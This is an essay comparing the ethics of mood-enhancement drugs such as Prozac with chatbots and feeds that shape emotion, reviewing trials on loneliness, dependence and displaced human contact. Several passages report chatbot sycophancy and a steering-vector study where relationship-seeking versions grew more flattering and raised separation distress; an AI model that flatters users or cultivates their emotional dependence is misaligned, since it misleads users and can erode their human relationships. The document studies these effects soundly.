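# What the ethics of mood enhancement drugs implies for AI systems that shape human emotion

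## What are mood enhancement drugs, and why compare AI systems with them?

Mood enhancement means raising the mood of someone who has no mood disorder, with a drug or by other means. Philosophers and doctors have argued for more than thirty years about whether healthy people should take antidepressants for this purpose. Chatbots and recommendation feeds now change how people feel too, and some of the older arguments may apply to them. Much of the drug debate goes back to a patient whom the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer calls Tess in *Listening to Prozac* (1993).

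Tess was the eldest of ten children in a poor housing project. Her father drank, and after he died her mother became depressed and never recovered. Tess brought up her siblings and then made a career of turning round struggling companies. In her early thirties, after a married man called Jim left her, she became depressed herself. Kramer started her on imipramine, an older antidepressant. Her symptoms went away and she told him she was herself again, but he was not satisfied, because she took union negotiators' attacks personally and sobbed whenever he mentioned Jim. When Prozac came onto the market, he switched her to it, and he writes that he wanted to restore her, not to transform her.

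Within weeks she had three dates a weekend and a partly new circle of friends. She dealt with the union without defensiveness, and she moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived. She stopped taking the drug after about nine months and continued to do well, though she was a little less sharp and carefree. Eight months later, during new negotiations, she asked to go back on it. "I'm not myself," she said. Kramer thought she might be relapsing, but he admits he prescribed the drug again even though he assumed he would be medicating lasting traits, such as her sensitivity to conflict.

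Kramer was struck that Tess had been inhibited and dutiful all her adult life. On imipramine, in what may have been the same state, she had felt like herself. After Prozac she regarded that state as a mild illness, so the drug had changed her standard for being well as well as her mood. (Whether there is a true self for a drug to uncover is a separate dispute.) But Tess is a single case, described by her own doctor. Scull (2024), in *How Anecdotes Sell Drugs*, a hostile review of the book's anniversary edition, points out that Kramer has described using his training in fiction to write and rewrite his case vignettes. The story is very good for raising questions, but it is weak evidence of what Prozac does to people in general.

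### Cosmetic psychopharmacology

Kramer also wondered what he would have done if Tess had come to him before she ever fell ill, wanting only to be a bit livelier. He coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for prescribing in that situation. In *Happiness and Sadness*, his testimony to the US President's Council on Bioethics, Kramer (2002) defined it as using medication to move a person from one normal state to another, equally normal state that the person desires more or that society rewards better. He added that the drug must not be addictive or pleasurable in itself, though the person may afterwards enjoy ordinary things more, and that it must have no side effects beyond those a rational person would accept for the benefit. Such a drug need not exist. Kramer set these conditions to remove worries about safety and about people getting high, so that any remaining unease would have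 to be moral.

The thought experiment is based on a real type of drug, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI). Nerve cells release serotonin to signal to one another and then take it back up. An SSRI blocks this reuptake, so more serotonin stays between the cells. Prozac (fluoxetine) was the first SSRI on the American market. Earlier antidepressants could kill in overdose or, in one class, when a patient ate cheese or drank certain red wines. Prozac largely avoided both dangers, and doctors are more willing to try a drug on someone who is barely ill when they see little risk. Scull puts Prozac's sales at $2.8 billion a year by 1998.

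Two early claims for these drugs have not held up. Prozac's maker, Eli Lilly, suggested that depression comes from a shortage of serotonin, but Scull cites a 2023 review that found no convincing evidence for this, and even Kramer now calls the link speculative. In his 2023 afterword, Kramer also concedes that doctors still have no drug that can sculpt personality. So the moral debate has largely been about an imagined drug, based on cases like Tess's. The arguments still have some value, but we can learn little about Prozac or a chatbot from an argument about a perfect mood drug until someone checks how closely either one resembles it.

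### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment relieves a disorder and enhancement improves on a normal condition, but it is hard to say where a disorder begins. Psychiatrists diagnose a depressive episode when someone has at least five of nine symptoms, severe enough, for fourteen days. Kramer told the Council that people with four symptoms, or with five for only ten days, have much the same risk of later trouble. He also described identical twins with the same timid, melancholy temperament. One becomes deeply depressed after an unhappy love affair, takes medication and ends up more cheerful than she had ever been. The other, who has never been ill, asks for the same medication. Under a rule that permits only treatment, the first twin can have the drug and the second cannot, even though they started out alike.

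Rangel (2007), in *Cosmetic Psychopharmacology and the Goals of Medicine*, discusses three more ordinary patients. Luis has become irritable and sleepless. Linda has been gloomy since childhood and finds that this interferes with her meditation. Larry feels fine but thinks fluoxetine would help him sell more cars. None of them has a diagnosis, so by the usual definition all three are asking for enhancement. Pamela Bjorklund, whose article Rangel is reviewing, disagrees. She considers it proper medicine to help Luis and Linda, because both suffer, but bad care to prescribe for Larry. Rangel would refuse Larry too but finds her reasoning weak, since doctors treat baldness and acne without calling them illnesses. Rangel also mentions research suggesting that the drug may do nothing for Larry, which is a simpler reason to refuse.

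The line also moves, because once a drug for a condition exists, doctors study milder and milder forms of the condition and start to count them as illness. Kramer calls this "diagnostic bracket creep." He does not think it is always a mistake, because the research may show that the milder forms do real harm.

### Mood and emotion

An emotion is a response to something in particular, while a mood is a general disposition that affects many such responses. Tess cried about Jim, but her weariness and lack of confidence were not about any one thing, and they showed at work as much as with men. Prozac seems to have changed her mood and, through it, her emotions. After a while, Jim's name no longer made her cry.

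Chatbots probably work in the opposite order, affecting emotions about particular events first and mood later. A person describes a quarrel or a failed exam, and the reply deals with that event. If the person's mood lifts over the following weeks, it does so through the combined effect of many such exchanges. This is an inference from how drugs and chatbots work. The order matters because an emotion can fit its object or fail to fit it (anger at someone who did nothing wrong does not fit), while it is much less clear what a mood would have to fit.

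### Three kinds of AI system

AI companions are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, and some companies design them for this purpose. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) focuses on design, and describes applications that prompt users to engage with them in an emotionally meaningful way. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are well-known examples. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) lists the usual features as human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory. Memory lets the program return to last week's worry, and a consistent persona gives the user a particular character to grow fond of. But the program affects users' feelings mainly through what it writes. People in romantic relationships with companions, interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), repeatedly described constant validation and reassurance that raised their confidence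 and eased their anxiety. Tess had also said that Prozac made her confident. Some interviewees described the relationship as largely one-sided, because they could focus almost entirely on their own needs.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are tools for questions and work, but many people also confide in them. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a shift from one-off transactions with AI to continuing social engagement. For emotional uses, general assistants may matter more than dedicated apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, reports a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. After a session, 77% often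 or sometimes felt better and 16% often or sometimes felt worse. These are reports from people who chose to use AI, so they cannot substitute for a trial. In the same group, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

Recommender systems choose which post, video or song a person sees next, usually by predicting the person's reaction from past behaviour. They affect feelings through what they show, not by comforting or arguing with the user. An evening's feed may be mostly posts that provoke outrage or mostly kitten videos. The user has normally asked for something to watch, not for a different mood, and may never notice that the selection had an effect. This sets recommenders apart from the other cases here, including that of Tess, who knew she was taking Prozac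 and what she wanted from it.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

Recent surveys put the share of adults who use AI for emotional purposes at anywhere from a tenth to a third, and the wording of the question explains much of the gap. Pew Research Center asked American adults directly about emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked more broadly about emotional purposes over a whole year (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). The figure in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) covers only regular users of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Elon pollsters used the broadest definition and included people who had used a language model merely to amuse themselves.

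| Survey | Who the figure covers | Share using AI this way |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 10% for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship |
| AISI | 2,028 people in the UK, published December 2025 | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular users among 2,000 UK adults, December 2025 | 31% for personal and emotional support |
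| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | 27% for any of seven personal uses, including entertainment |

The two American figures are closer than they look. Of the 27% in the Elon survey, 32% had used AI to discuss their feelings or things on their minds, or about 9% of adult internet users. One in ten is therefore a reasonable estimate for American adults, and many more do it occasionally or in a lighter way. Among Americans under 30, the figure is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

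Counting messages instead of people gives a much smaller share. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and takes this as a reason to doubt that AI is becoming anyone's therapist. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of use under "Expressing", a broader category that also includes exploration and play. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion is about 47 million messages a day, and a person who asks ChatGPT for recipes all week can also confide in it once about something important.

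### What the comparison has to show

In rough outline, an argument from analogy starts with a feature of a mood drug that makes giving it to a healthy person troubling or acceptable. If an AI system shares that feature, it is troubling or acceptable for the same reason, unless some other difference between the two matters. The main task is to show that the AI system has the feature. It isn't enough that both make people feel better, since holidays do too.

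In the Elon survey, 64% of the users agreed that they can be their "real self" with AI, but they may not mean what Tess meant by similar words. Tess was describing who she was all day, at work and with men. Someone who feels free to speak openly to a chatbot may be no different after the conversation ends.

Kramer's own method is more useful. He asked the Council to imagine a perfectly harmless way of reaching the same result, and then to consider whether the result was still troubling. If it is, the objection is to the result, and it should also apply to a chatbot that produces the same result. If it isn't, the objection was to the means, and we have to look at how the chatbot works. Chatbots don't cause side effects like the dry mouth and weight gain Tess had on imipramine. Kramer also noted that psychotherapy meets every condition of cosmetic psychopharmacology except being a medication,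 and that people accept it. A chatbot that improves someone's mood through conversation seems at first more like the therapist than the pill.

An AI companion does not meet all of Kramer's conditions, however. He ruled out drugs that are a pleasure to take, and many users take pleasure in the conversation itself. In this respect a companion is more like gin and cocaine, which he compared with Prozac, than like Prozac. He also thought that therapists put more intimate pressure on a patient's decisions than drug companies do, but in a less organised and less global way. An AI companion could combine a therapist's intimacy with a drug company's reach. Both applications to AI are inferences from Kramer's 2002 remarks, which were not about AI.

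The drug debate left many questions open. Do antidepressants do anything for people who are not ill, and can those people stop taking them? If a therapist may make a melancholy person more cheerful by talking, what is wrong with using a pill, and is the new mood still the person's own? Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the Council, asked Kramer whether something would have gone wrong if a man lost his wife of twenty-five years and carried on buoyantly, a question about whether feelings ought to fit the facts. The philosopher Carl Elliott defended alienation as a valuable trait that psychiatry should not treat as a symptom. Kramer himself worried about a woman, abused as a child, who gets only Prozac from a society that prefers to ignore what happened to her. He also imagined a boss who sends a salesman away until his medication level is adequate, which raises the questions of who controls the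 dose, whose interests it serves and what rules should apply.

Few researchers have applied these questions to AI systems. Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp, who have both written at length on enhancement drugs, are among those who have. With Voinea, Register and other colleagues, they ask what responsibilities AI companies have for the effects of chatbots on users. They start from a chatbot's power to persuade through language, which no pill has and which someone reasoning from Prozac could easily overlook.

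## Do the drugs or the AI systems make healthy people feel better?

Kramer asked the Council to imagine a mood drug that works on people who are not ill. Only trials can show whether any real drug does this, or whether a chatbot does. Unfortunately the two kinds of trial are hard to compare. Drug researchers screen their volunteers for mental illness and mostly measure mood and personality. Chatbot researchers usually take whoever signs up, and they mostly measure loneliness, which affects mood but is not the same thing. (Recommender systems need different evidence, chiefly experiments that change what people see in their feeds.)

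### Antidepressants in healthy volunteers

In a four-week double-blind trial, Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave about fifty healthy volunteers either a placebo or 20 mg a day of paroxetine, an SSRI. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues, 2012) summarises the drug's effects as more sociable behaviour and less negative affect, meaning unpleasant feelings such as fear, sadness and hostility. Pleasant feelings did not increase. Psychologists treat pleasant and unpleasant feelings as separate dimensions, so a drug can reduce one without increasing the other.

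To measure sociability, the researchers paired each volunteer on paroxetine with one on placebo and gave each pair ten minutes to solve picture puzzles while a hidden camera recorded them. After a week the paroxetine group was more cooperative, making more suggestions and giving fewer orders. By the fourth week the groups no longer differed significantly. Volunteers with more of the drug in their blood tended to change more, which is some evidence that the drug was responsible. The volunteer with the highest level said they used to think about good and bad, "but now I don't; I'm in a ..."

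*Alteration of Personality by Serotonergic Intervention*, a critical letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, asked whether such changes are permanent. It said the researchers could easily have retested the volunteers some months after they stopped the drug, but had not done so.

Knorr and colleagues tested whether escitalopram, another SSRI, changes neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low spirits. They gave 80 healthy Danes, who each had a parent or sibling with a history of depression, either 10 mg of the drug a day or a placebo for four weeks. On one questionnaire, the average neuroticism score fell by three points on the drug and rose by one on placebo. On another, it fell slightly more on placebo than on the drug. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the drug did not significantly affect depressive symptoms.

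However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A four-point gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and a trial with fewer than 40 people in each group will miss a real difference of that size more often than it detects one. The participants also had very little room to improve, since at least half of them scored 1 or 0 on the depression scale before they took anything.

Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues (2008), in *Antidepressants for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals*, searched for every trial that had compared a modern antidepressant with a placebo in healthy people. They found 135 articles and could analyse 65 statistically. A single dose had no significant effect on mood and made people slightly less alert. In trials with repeated doses, which lasted two weeks on average, the effect on mood grew steadily but became significant only at the last measurement. Healthy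 people, like patients, may need several weeks on the drug before it does much, or the result could be chance, because the reviewers tested many outcomes and time points. They concluded that there was little evidence for the popular belief that antidepressants improve healthy people's mood, but thought the trials could not settle the question because most were designed to study something else.

More recent evidence has not changed the picture much. *Focus on neuroenhancement* (Massa, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 123 papers on enhancing substances of all kinds and still called the evidence for their efficacy "controversial." In *Incidental Enhancement* (2009), a lecture he gave in Tübingen twenty years after Prozac's arrival, Kramer apologised for having little to report because there had been "scant progress" in psychiatric drugs. Researchers had found new drugs for attention and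 memory, but he thought a list of innovative ones for mood and personality would be short. He also thought the moral debate had not advanced.

### Emotional blunting and other side effects

Some people who take SSRIs report emotional blunting, meaning that they feel less of everything, including affection and enjoyment. Langley and colleagues (2023) reported that escitalopram reduced sensitivity to reward. This may partly explain the blunting, since people who respond less to good outcomes will probably enjoy them less. The paroxetine trial gives this only faint support, because pleasant feelings fell slightly in the first week, but not significantly.

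Blunting is an awkward side effect because it may come from the same process as the benefit. A volunteer may be glad to feel less hostile and less afraid, while the volunteer's partner may mainly notice that the volunteer seems to care less about everything. What counts as a side effect also depends partly on what the person wanted treated. In his 2009 lecture, Kramer described a patient who wanted treatment for compulsive hair-pulling, and imagined a scrupulous doctor having to warn her that she might also feel more contented as a side effect.

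In both trials, the drug had clearer effects on sexual function than on happiness. Volunteers on paroxetine reported delayed orgasms, and those on escitalopram had more sexual problems than the placebo group, though they also slept better.

Chatbots probably do not blunt feeling the way a drug might, because they address feelings about particular events. The main chatbot trials did not measure blunting, so this is an inference.

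### Relief after a conversation

There is better evidence that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some by De Freitas, in which people felt less lonely straight after talking to an AI companion. Talking to the companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seems to have come mainly from feeling heard. People who used the companion daily for a week continued to benefit, but the benefit did not build up from one session to the next.

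This fits the Elon survey, in which most users said they often or sometimes felt better after a session. It is nearly the opposite of the drug results. Antidepressants do nothing for a healthy person's mood on the first day, and if they help at all, they help a little more over the weeks.

A chatbot experiment can't have a true placebo because volunteers usually know they are talking to an AI. Some will report feeling better because they expected to, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became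 less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

De Freitas points out that the students had met their human partners briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. This could explain why the human partner did better than the chatbot, but not why a chatbot designed to be supportive did no better than writing one sentence a day. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which a companion designed for wellness improved students' wellbeing compared with having no companion, but keeping a journal might have done that too.

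### Wellbeing over weeks and months

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone on a device, with similar rewards and advertisements, so a difference between the groups would probably have come from the companionship. Participants did their task more than six days a week on average, which the researchers checked with timestamped screenshots. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

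The participants' own opinions were more favourable. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, and by the last day the correlation was strong (0.71). Yet these people did not score significantly higher on the social health scale. They may have noticed some benefit that the scale missed. They may also have liked the chatbot and credited it with benefits it did not provide, in which case surveys of satisfied users will tend to overstate how much companions help. Drugs have a similar problem. Repantis and colleagues expected that some healthy people would want antidepressants even if trials showed no effect, simply because they anticipated one.

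Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, they reported that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. But every group used ChatGPT, so we cannot know whether it caused either change, especially since people who join a study at a lonely time often become less lonely anyway.

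The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is more cautious. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. But the researchers did not assign the extra use, so it may not have caused the worse outcomes, since a participant having a bad month might well talk to ChatGPT for longer.

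The longest studies have the same weakness. 404 Media reported on a study that followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months and linked heavier chatbot use with greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and approached them again about a year later. Nobody assigned these people to use the app or to stay away from it. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to be doing so a year later, and continued use went with lower wellbeing. The effect was too small to notice in a friend: someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive ended up, through continued use, about 0.03 of a standard deviation lower in wellbeing.

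Only 439 of the 1,182 participants took the second survey, mainly because most of them had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had been less happy at the start, on average, and had used Character.AI less intensively. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the 743 people who did not return.

An earlier survey by the same team is another reason for caution. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, which fits the later study. But people who used it more intensively overall had higher wellbeing, the opposite of what the team found a year later. People with few friends were also more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, so loneliness may be at least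 as much a cause of chatbot use as a result of it.

Chatbots have a better record when developers design them explicitly for psychological support, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite in the same paper. The Therabot trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) is the obvious comparison with the companion studies, but its participants had clinical symptoms, so it tested a treatment. People who are depressed or very anxious have a lot of room to improve, whereas the healthy Danes who took escitalopram had almost none. A good result from Therabot therefore wouldn't show that chatbots make healthy people feel better, just as an antidepressant's success with depressed patients doesn't show that it would help Larry, the car salesman who already felt fine.

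A chatbot can make a healthy person feel less lonely for a while. Nobody has shown that an ordinary AI companion or assistant makes healthy people happier in the long run, and there is only slightly more evidence that it makes them less happy.

### Less human contact as a side effect

The side effect that most worries chatbot researchers is the loss of human contact. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) revisits data from the trial with 981 ChatGPT users. At the start and end of the trial, the researchers had asked participants whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI about personal matters. In the group that had personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that had open-ended conversations, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly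 changed among people who discussed only non-personal topics.

This is stronger evidence than the link between heavy use and poor outcomes, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. People in all three groups used ChatGPT every day, so the non-personal group serves as a control for the effect of talking about oneself. The conversations took only about five minutes a day and used an ordinary version of ChatGPT, not one set up as a companion.

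However, the revised analysis of the same trial found no significant difference between the groups in how much people socialised. Four weeks may be too short for a new preference for confiding in an AI to change someone's habits, or people may say they would choose the AI and then ring a friend anyway. The new preference could even be sensible, since someone who learns that ChatGPT gives decent advice at two in the morning has a good reason to rate it more highly. Shi and colleagues still see a danger, because confiding in people is one of the ways friendships form and last.

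The Replika trial gives a different impression. After one week and again after two, people who chatted with Replika wanted company and someone to talk to more than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week). The difference had disappeared by the end. It is hard to say whether this was good news. The chatbot may have given people an appetite for conversation, or it may have reminded them of what they lacked. Either way, it had not satisfied their wish for company. (Whether people come to want more of the chatbot itself is a separate matter, and it is the one on which a UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that act as if they want a bond, has most to offer.)

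In the one-year study, people who were more engaged with Character.AI spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as time with the chatbot replacing time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. A man whose friends moved away before he started using Character.AI would also fit their results.

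If displacement does happen, it differs ethically from a drug's side effects because it is harder to notice and also affects other people. A volunteer on paroxetine knows that something has changed, whereas someone who gradually stops confiding in a sister may only think that the chatbot is easier to talk to. Zhang and colleagues point out that when users give their time to an AI, their friends and relatives lose company and support too. Those friends and relatives have not agreed to this, and surveys of chatbot users leave them out.

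### How weak evidence changes the ethical question

Repantis and colleagues thought that if trials could not show any effect, further debate about using antidepressants to enhance healthy people should wait until someone proved that the drugs do this. Kramer took a different approach, repeating in 2009 that even if Prozac turned out to cause a serious illness, we would learn little from this about how a capsule can so alter a person's sense of self.

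They are answering different questions. Kramer is right that we can use an imaginary drug to think about whether contentment from a pill would be a person's own, because the answer does not depend on any trial. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe for Larry needs to know what the drug will do, and for that decision Repantis and colleagues have the better argument. Kramer's own definition of cosmetic psychopharmacology ruled out side effects that a rational person would not accept for the benefit. For a healthy person, the benefit of an SSRI is uncertain and the sexual side effects are fairly well established, so on present evidence the drug fails his test even without a moral objection to it.

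The same test gives a less clear answer for chatbots. Feeling less lonely for an evening is a modest but real benefit, and many people reasonably spend evenings on things that do them no lasting good. But that benefit would justify only a small side effect, and nobody yet knows how much chatbots displace human contact. The evidence does rule out the claim that companion chatbots cure loneliness, so a company that sells one on that basis is promising something the trials have not found.

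Some objections are also less serious if the effects are weak. A critic may fear that drugs will make people put up with bad jobs, but a drug that barely changes healthy people's mood will not keep many of them in one. This reply works less well for chatbots, because even brief relief could matter if it comes when someone would otherwise have phoned a friend or complained to the boss. No trial has tested this directly, and average loneliness scores would be a poor way to detect it.

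The chatbot results are also provisional because the systems change. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and a company can change its companion's behaviour with a single update. Paroxetine is the same molecule it was in 1998, so a trial of it does not go out of date. Kramer waited twenty years for better mood drugs and had almost no progress to report, but a more effective chatbot may arrive within two years. The old arguments about a mood enhancer that really works may therefore turn out to be more useful for AI than they were for Prozac.

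In the same lecture, Kramer described "incidental enhancement." He imagined a town that adds a little lithium to its water to protect people's brains from disease, and whose inhabitants become less melancholy as a result. They voted for the lithium to improve their health, and hardly anyone considered how it would change their temperament. Shi and colleagues describe what seems to be a similar effect with chatbots, although they do not mention Kramer. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague while explaining the problem, and gets sympathy along with the draft. The worker never decided to try a mood enhancer, and so had no reason to ask whether it works or what harm it might do. Shi and colleagues propose that a chatbot should tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, which would at least give them a chance to ask those questions.

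## Do people become dependent on them?

A mood enhancer may be hard to give up even if it does little good. People call this dependence, but they use the word for at least four things: tolerance, withdrawal symptoms, craving and reasonable reliance. A person can have one of these without the others.

Someone develops tolerance when the same amount of a drug does less than it used to, or when they need more of it for the same effect. Withdrawal symptoms appear when someone stops taking the drug, like the headache a heavy coffee drinker gets on a day without coffee. Both can result from the body adapting to a drug, and *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs*, a paper on drugs that act on the brain, suggests that this may happen with any class of drug. Neither is enough to make someone an addict in the ordinary sense. But American psychiatrists can diagnose a substance use disorder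 from just two criteria, and tolerance and withdrawal are both on the list. *Controversies in Assessment, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Kratom Use Disorder* points out that, taken literally, this rule would give the diagnosis to many people who take prescribed psychiatric drugs.

Craving is closer to what most people mean by addiction. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette and barely enjoy it. People can also reasonably rely on something without craving it. Short-sighted people, for example, depend on glasses because glasses help them see.

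### Stopping an SSRI

Stopping an SSRI causes withdrawal symptoms in some people, including dizziness, nausea, insomnia and irritability. Many researchers prefer to call these discontinuation symptoms. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) combined 79 studies covering 21,002 patients. After stopping an antidepressant, 31% had at least one symptom, but so did 17% of those who stopped a placebo. People sometimes have these symptoms anyway, and those who expect them are more likely to notice them. In the trials that compared drug and placebo directly, the difference was only 8 percentage points. Severe symptoms affected 2.8% of people after an antidepressant and 0.6% after a placebo.

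*Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025) found that a week after stopping antidepressants, patients had about one more symptom on a standard checklist than people who had stayed on the drug or had been taking a placebo. Dizziness was the most common symptom, affecting about six more people in every hundred than in the placebo group. Stopping was not associated with symptoms of depression, so the researchers think that someone who becomes depressed later is probably having a relapse.

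Tess had been off Prozac for eight months when she told Kramer that she was not herself. According to the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline, symptoms from stopping an antidepressant generally start within a few days and clear up within a few weeks, although some people have reported much longer ones. Withdrawal is therefore an unlikely explanation for her request to resume the drug. Either her illness was returning, as Kramer suspected, or she had found that she preferred life on Prozac.

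*Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues, 2025) disputes the low figures, arguing that most of the studies Henssler and colleagues used recorded only the symptoms that patients happened to mention. Its reanalysis of the five studies that asked about symptoms systematically found that 55% of people had at least one. But those studies included only 601 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 81%, and the reanalysis did not subtract the symptoms people get after stopping a placebo. A reply, *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025), cites a study in which 44% of people reported symptoms on a checklist after stopping a placebo. Asking about every symptom seems to find more real withdrawal symptoms, but also more symptoms that stopping the drug did not cause.

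Moncrieff and colleagues have a better point about long-term use. In the studies that Henssler and colleagues combined, people had taken the drugs for less than six months on average, whereas half of British users have taken them for more than a year. Baethge and colleagues answer that three meta-analyses found no significant link between length of treatment and symptoms, but they accept that the question is open. There is also little evidence on symptoms that last six weeks or more. Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, found only seven studies that met their criteria. Most people who stop after a few months can expect mild trouble or none, but there are no comparably good figures for people who stop after ten years.

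These figures also come from patients. Healthy people probably get withdrawal symptoms too, since their bodies presumably adapt to the drug as well, but this is an inference. Henssler and colleagues associated both drugs used in the healthy-volunteer trials with worse withdrawal, escitalopram with more frequent symptoms and paroxetine with more severe ones.

*Esketamine vs Midazolam in Boosting the Efficacy of Oral Antidepressants* cites estimates that between 9% and 57% of depressed patients stop responding to a drug that used to work. This may be a sign of tolerance, but some of these patients may have become more ill for other reasons.

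SSRIs don't seem to produce much craving. They take weeks to work, so a single pill brings no reward. The list of substances that American psychiatrists associate with use disorders includes caffeine but not antidepressants. But all the articles reviewed in *Are antidepressants addictive?* (Turki, Elleuch and colleagues, 2023) linked the drugs to withdrawal symptoms, and some also reported psychological dependence.

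Many patients have a good reason to rely on them. Among people whose depression has lifted on an antidepressant, staying on it cuts the risk of relapse from about 40% to 20%, according to *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*. Larry, the car salesman, has no depression to relapse into, so he would risk withdrawal without getting this protection. An SSRI may well meet Kramer's condition that a cosmetic drug must not be addictive, but withdrawal is another side effect to count against it.

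### Giving people a dose of friendliness

The best evidence on dependence and chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, as a drug trial varies the dose. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the user's life.

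Researchers could simply instruct a chatbot to be warm or cold, but a participant can undo this by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces a reply. The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other formal and distant. They then trained a further list of numbers, the vector, to make the first kind of reply more likely when they added it at one particular layer and less likely when they subtracted it. If *h* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* for the vector, the steered model continues its calculation from

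*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it becomes cold and businesslike. The trial used these three doses and the two halfway between them.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model, a version of Meta's Llama, seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies remained coherent. But its sycophancy score also rose, from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the main trial used. The friendlier versions were therefore probably also more flattering, and the trial cannot fully separate friendliness from flattery.

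In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose and a conversation topic, either their own emotional life or British government policy. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference.

### Liking less and wanting more

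After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change looks like tolerance, because people grew tired of the relationship-seeking versions. The rest came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. On average, people didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage.

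Meanwhile people became sadder about parting from the AI. Each week they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, and slightly faster in the relationship-seeking ones, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. Some of this may have been sadness about the end of an easy paid job, but the researchers paid all the groups alike, so the money cannot explain the difference between versions. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

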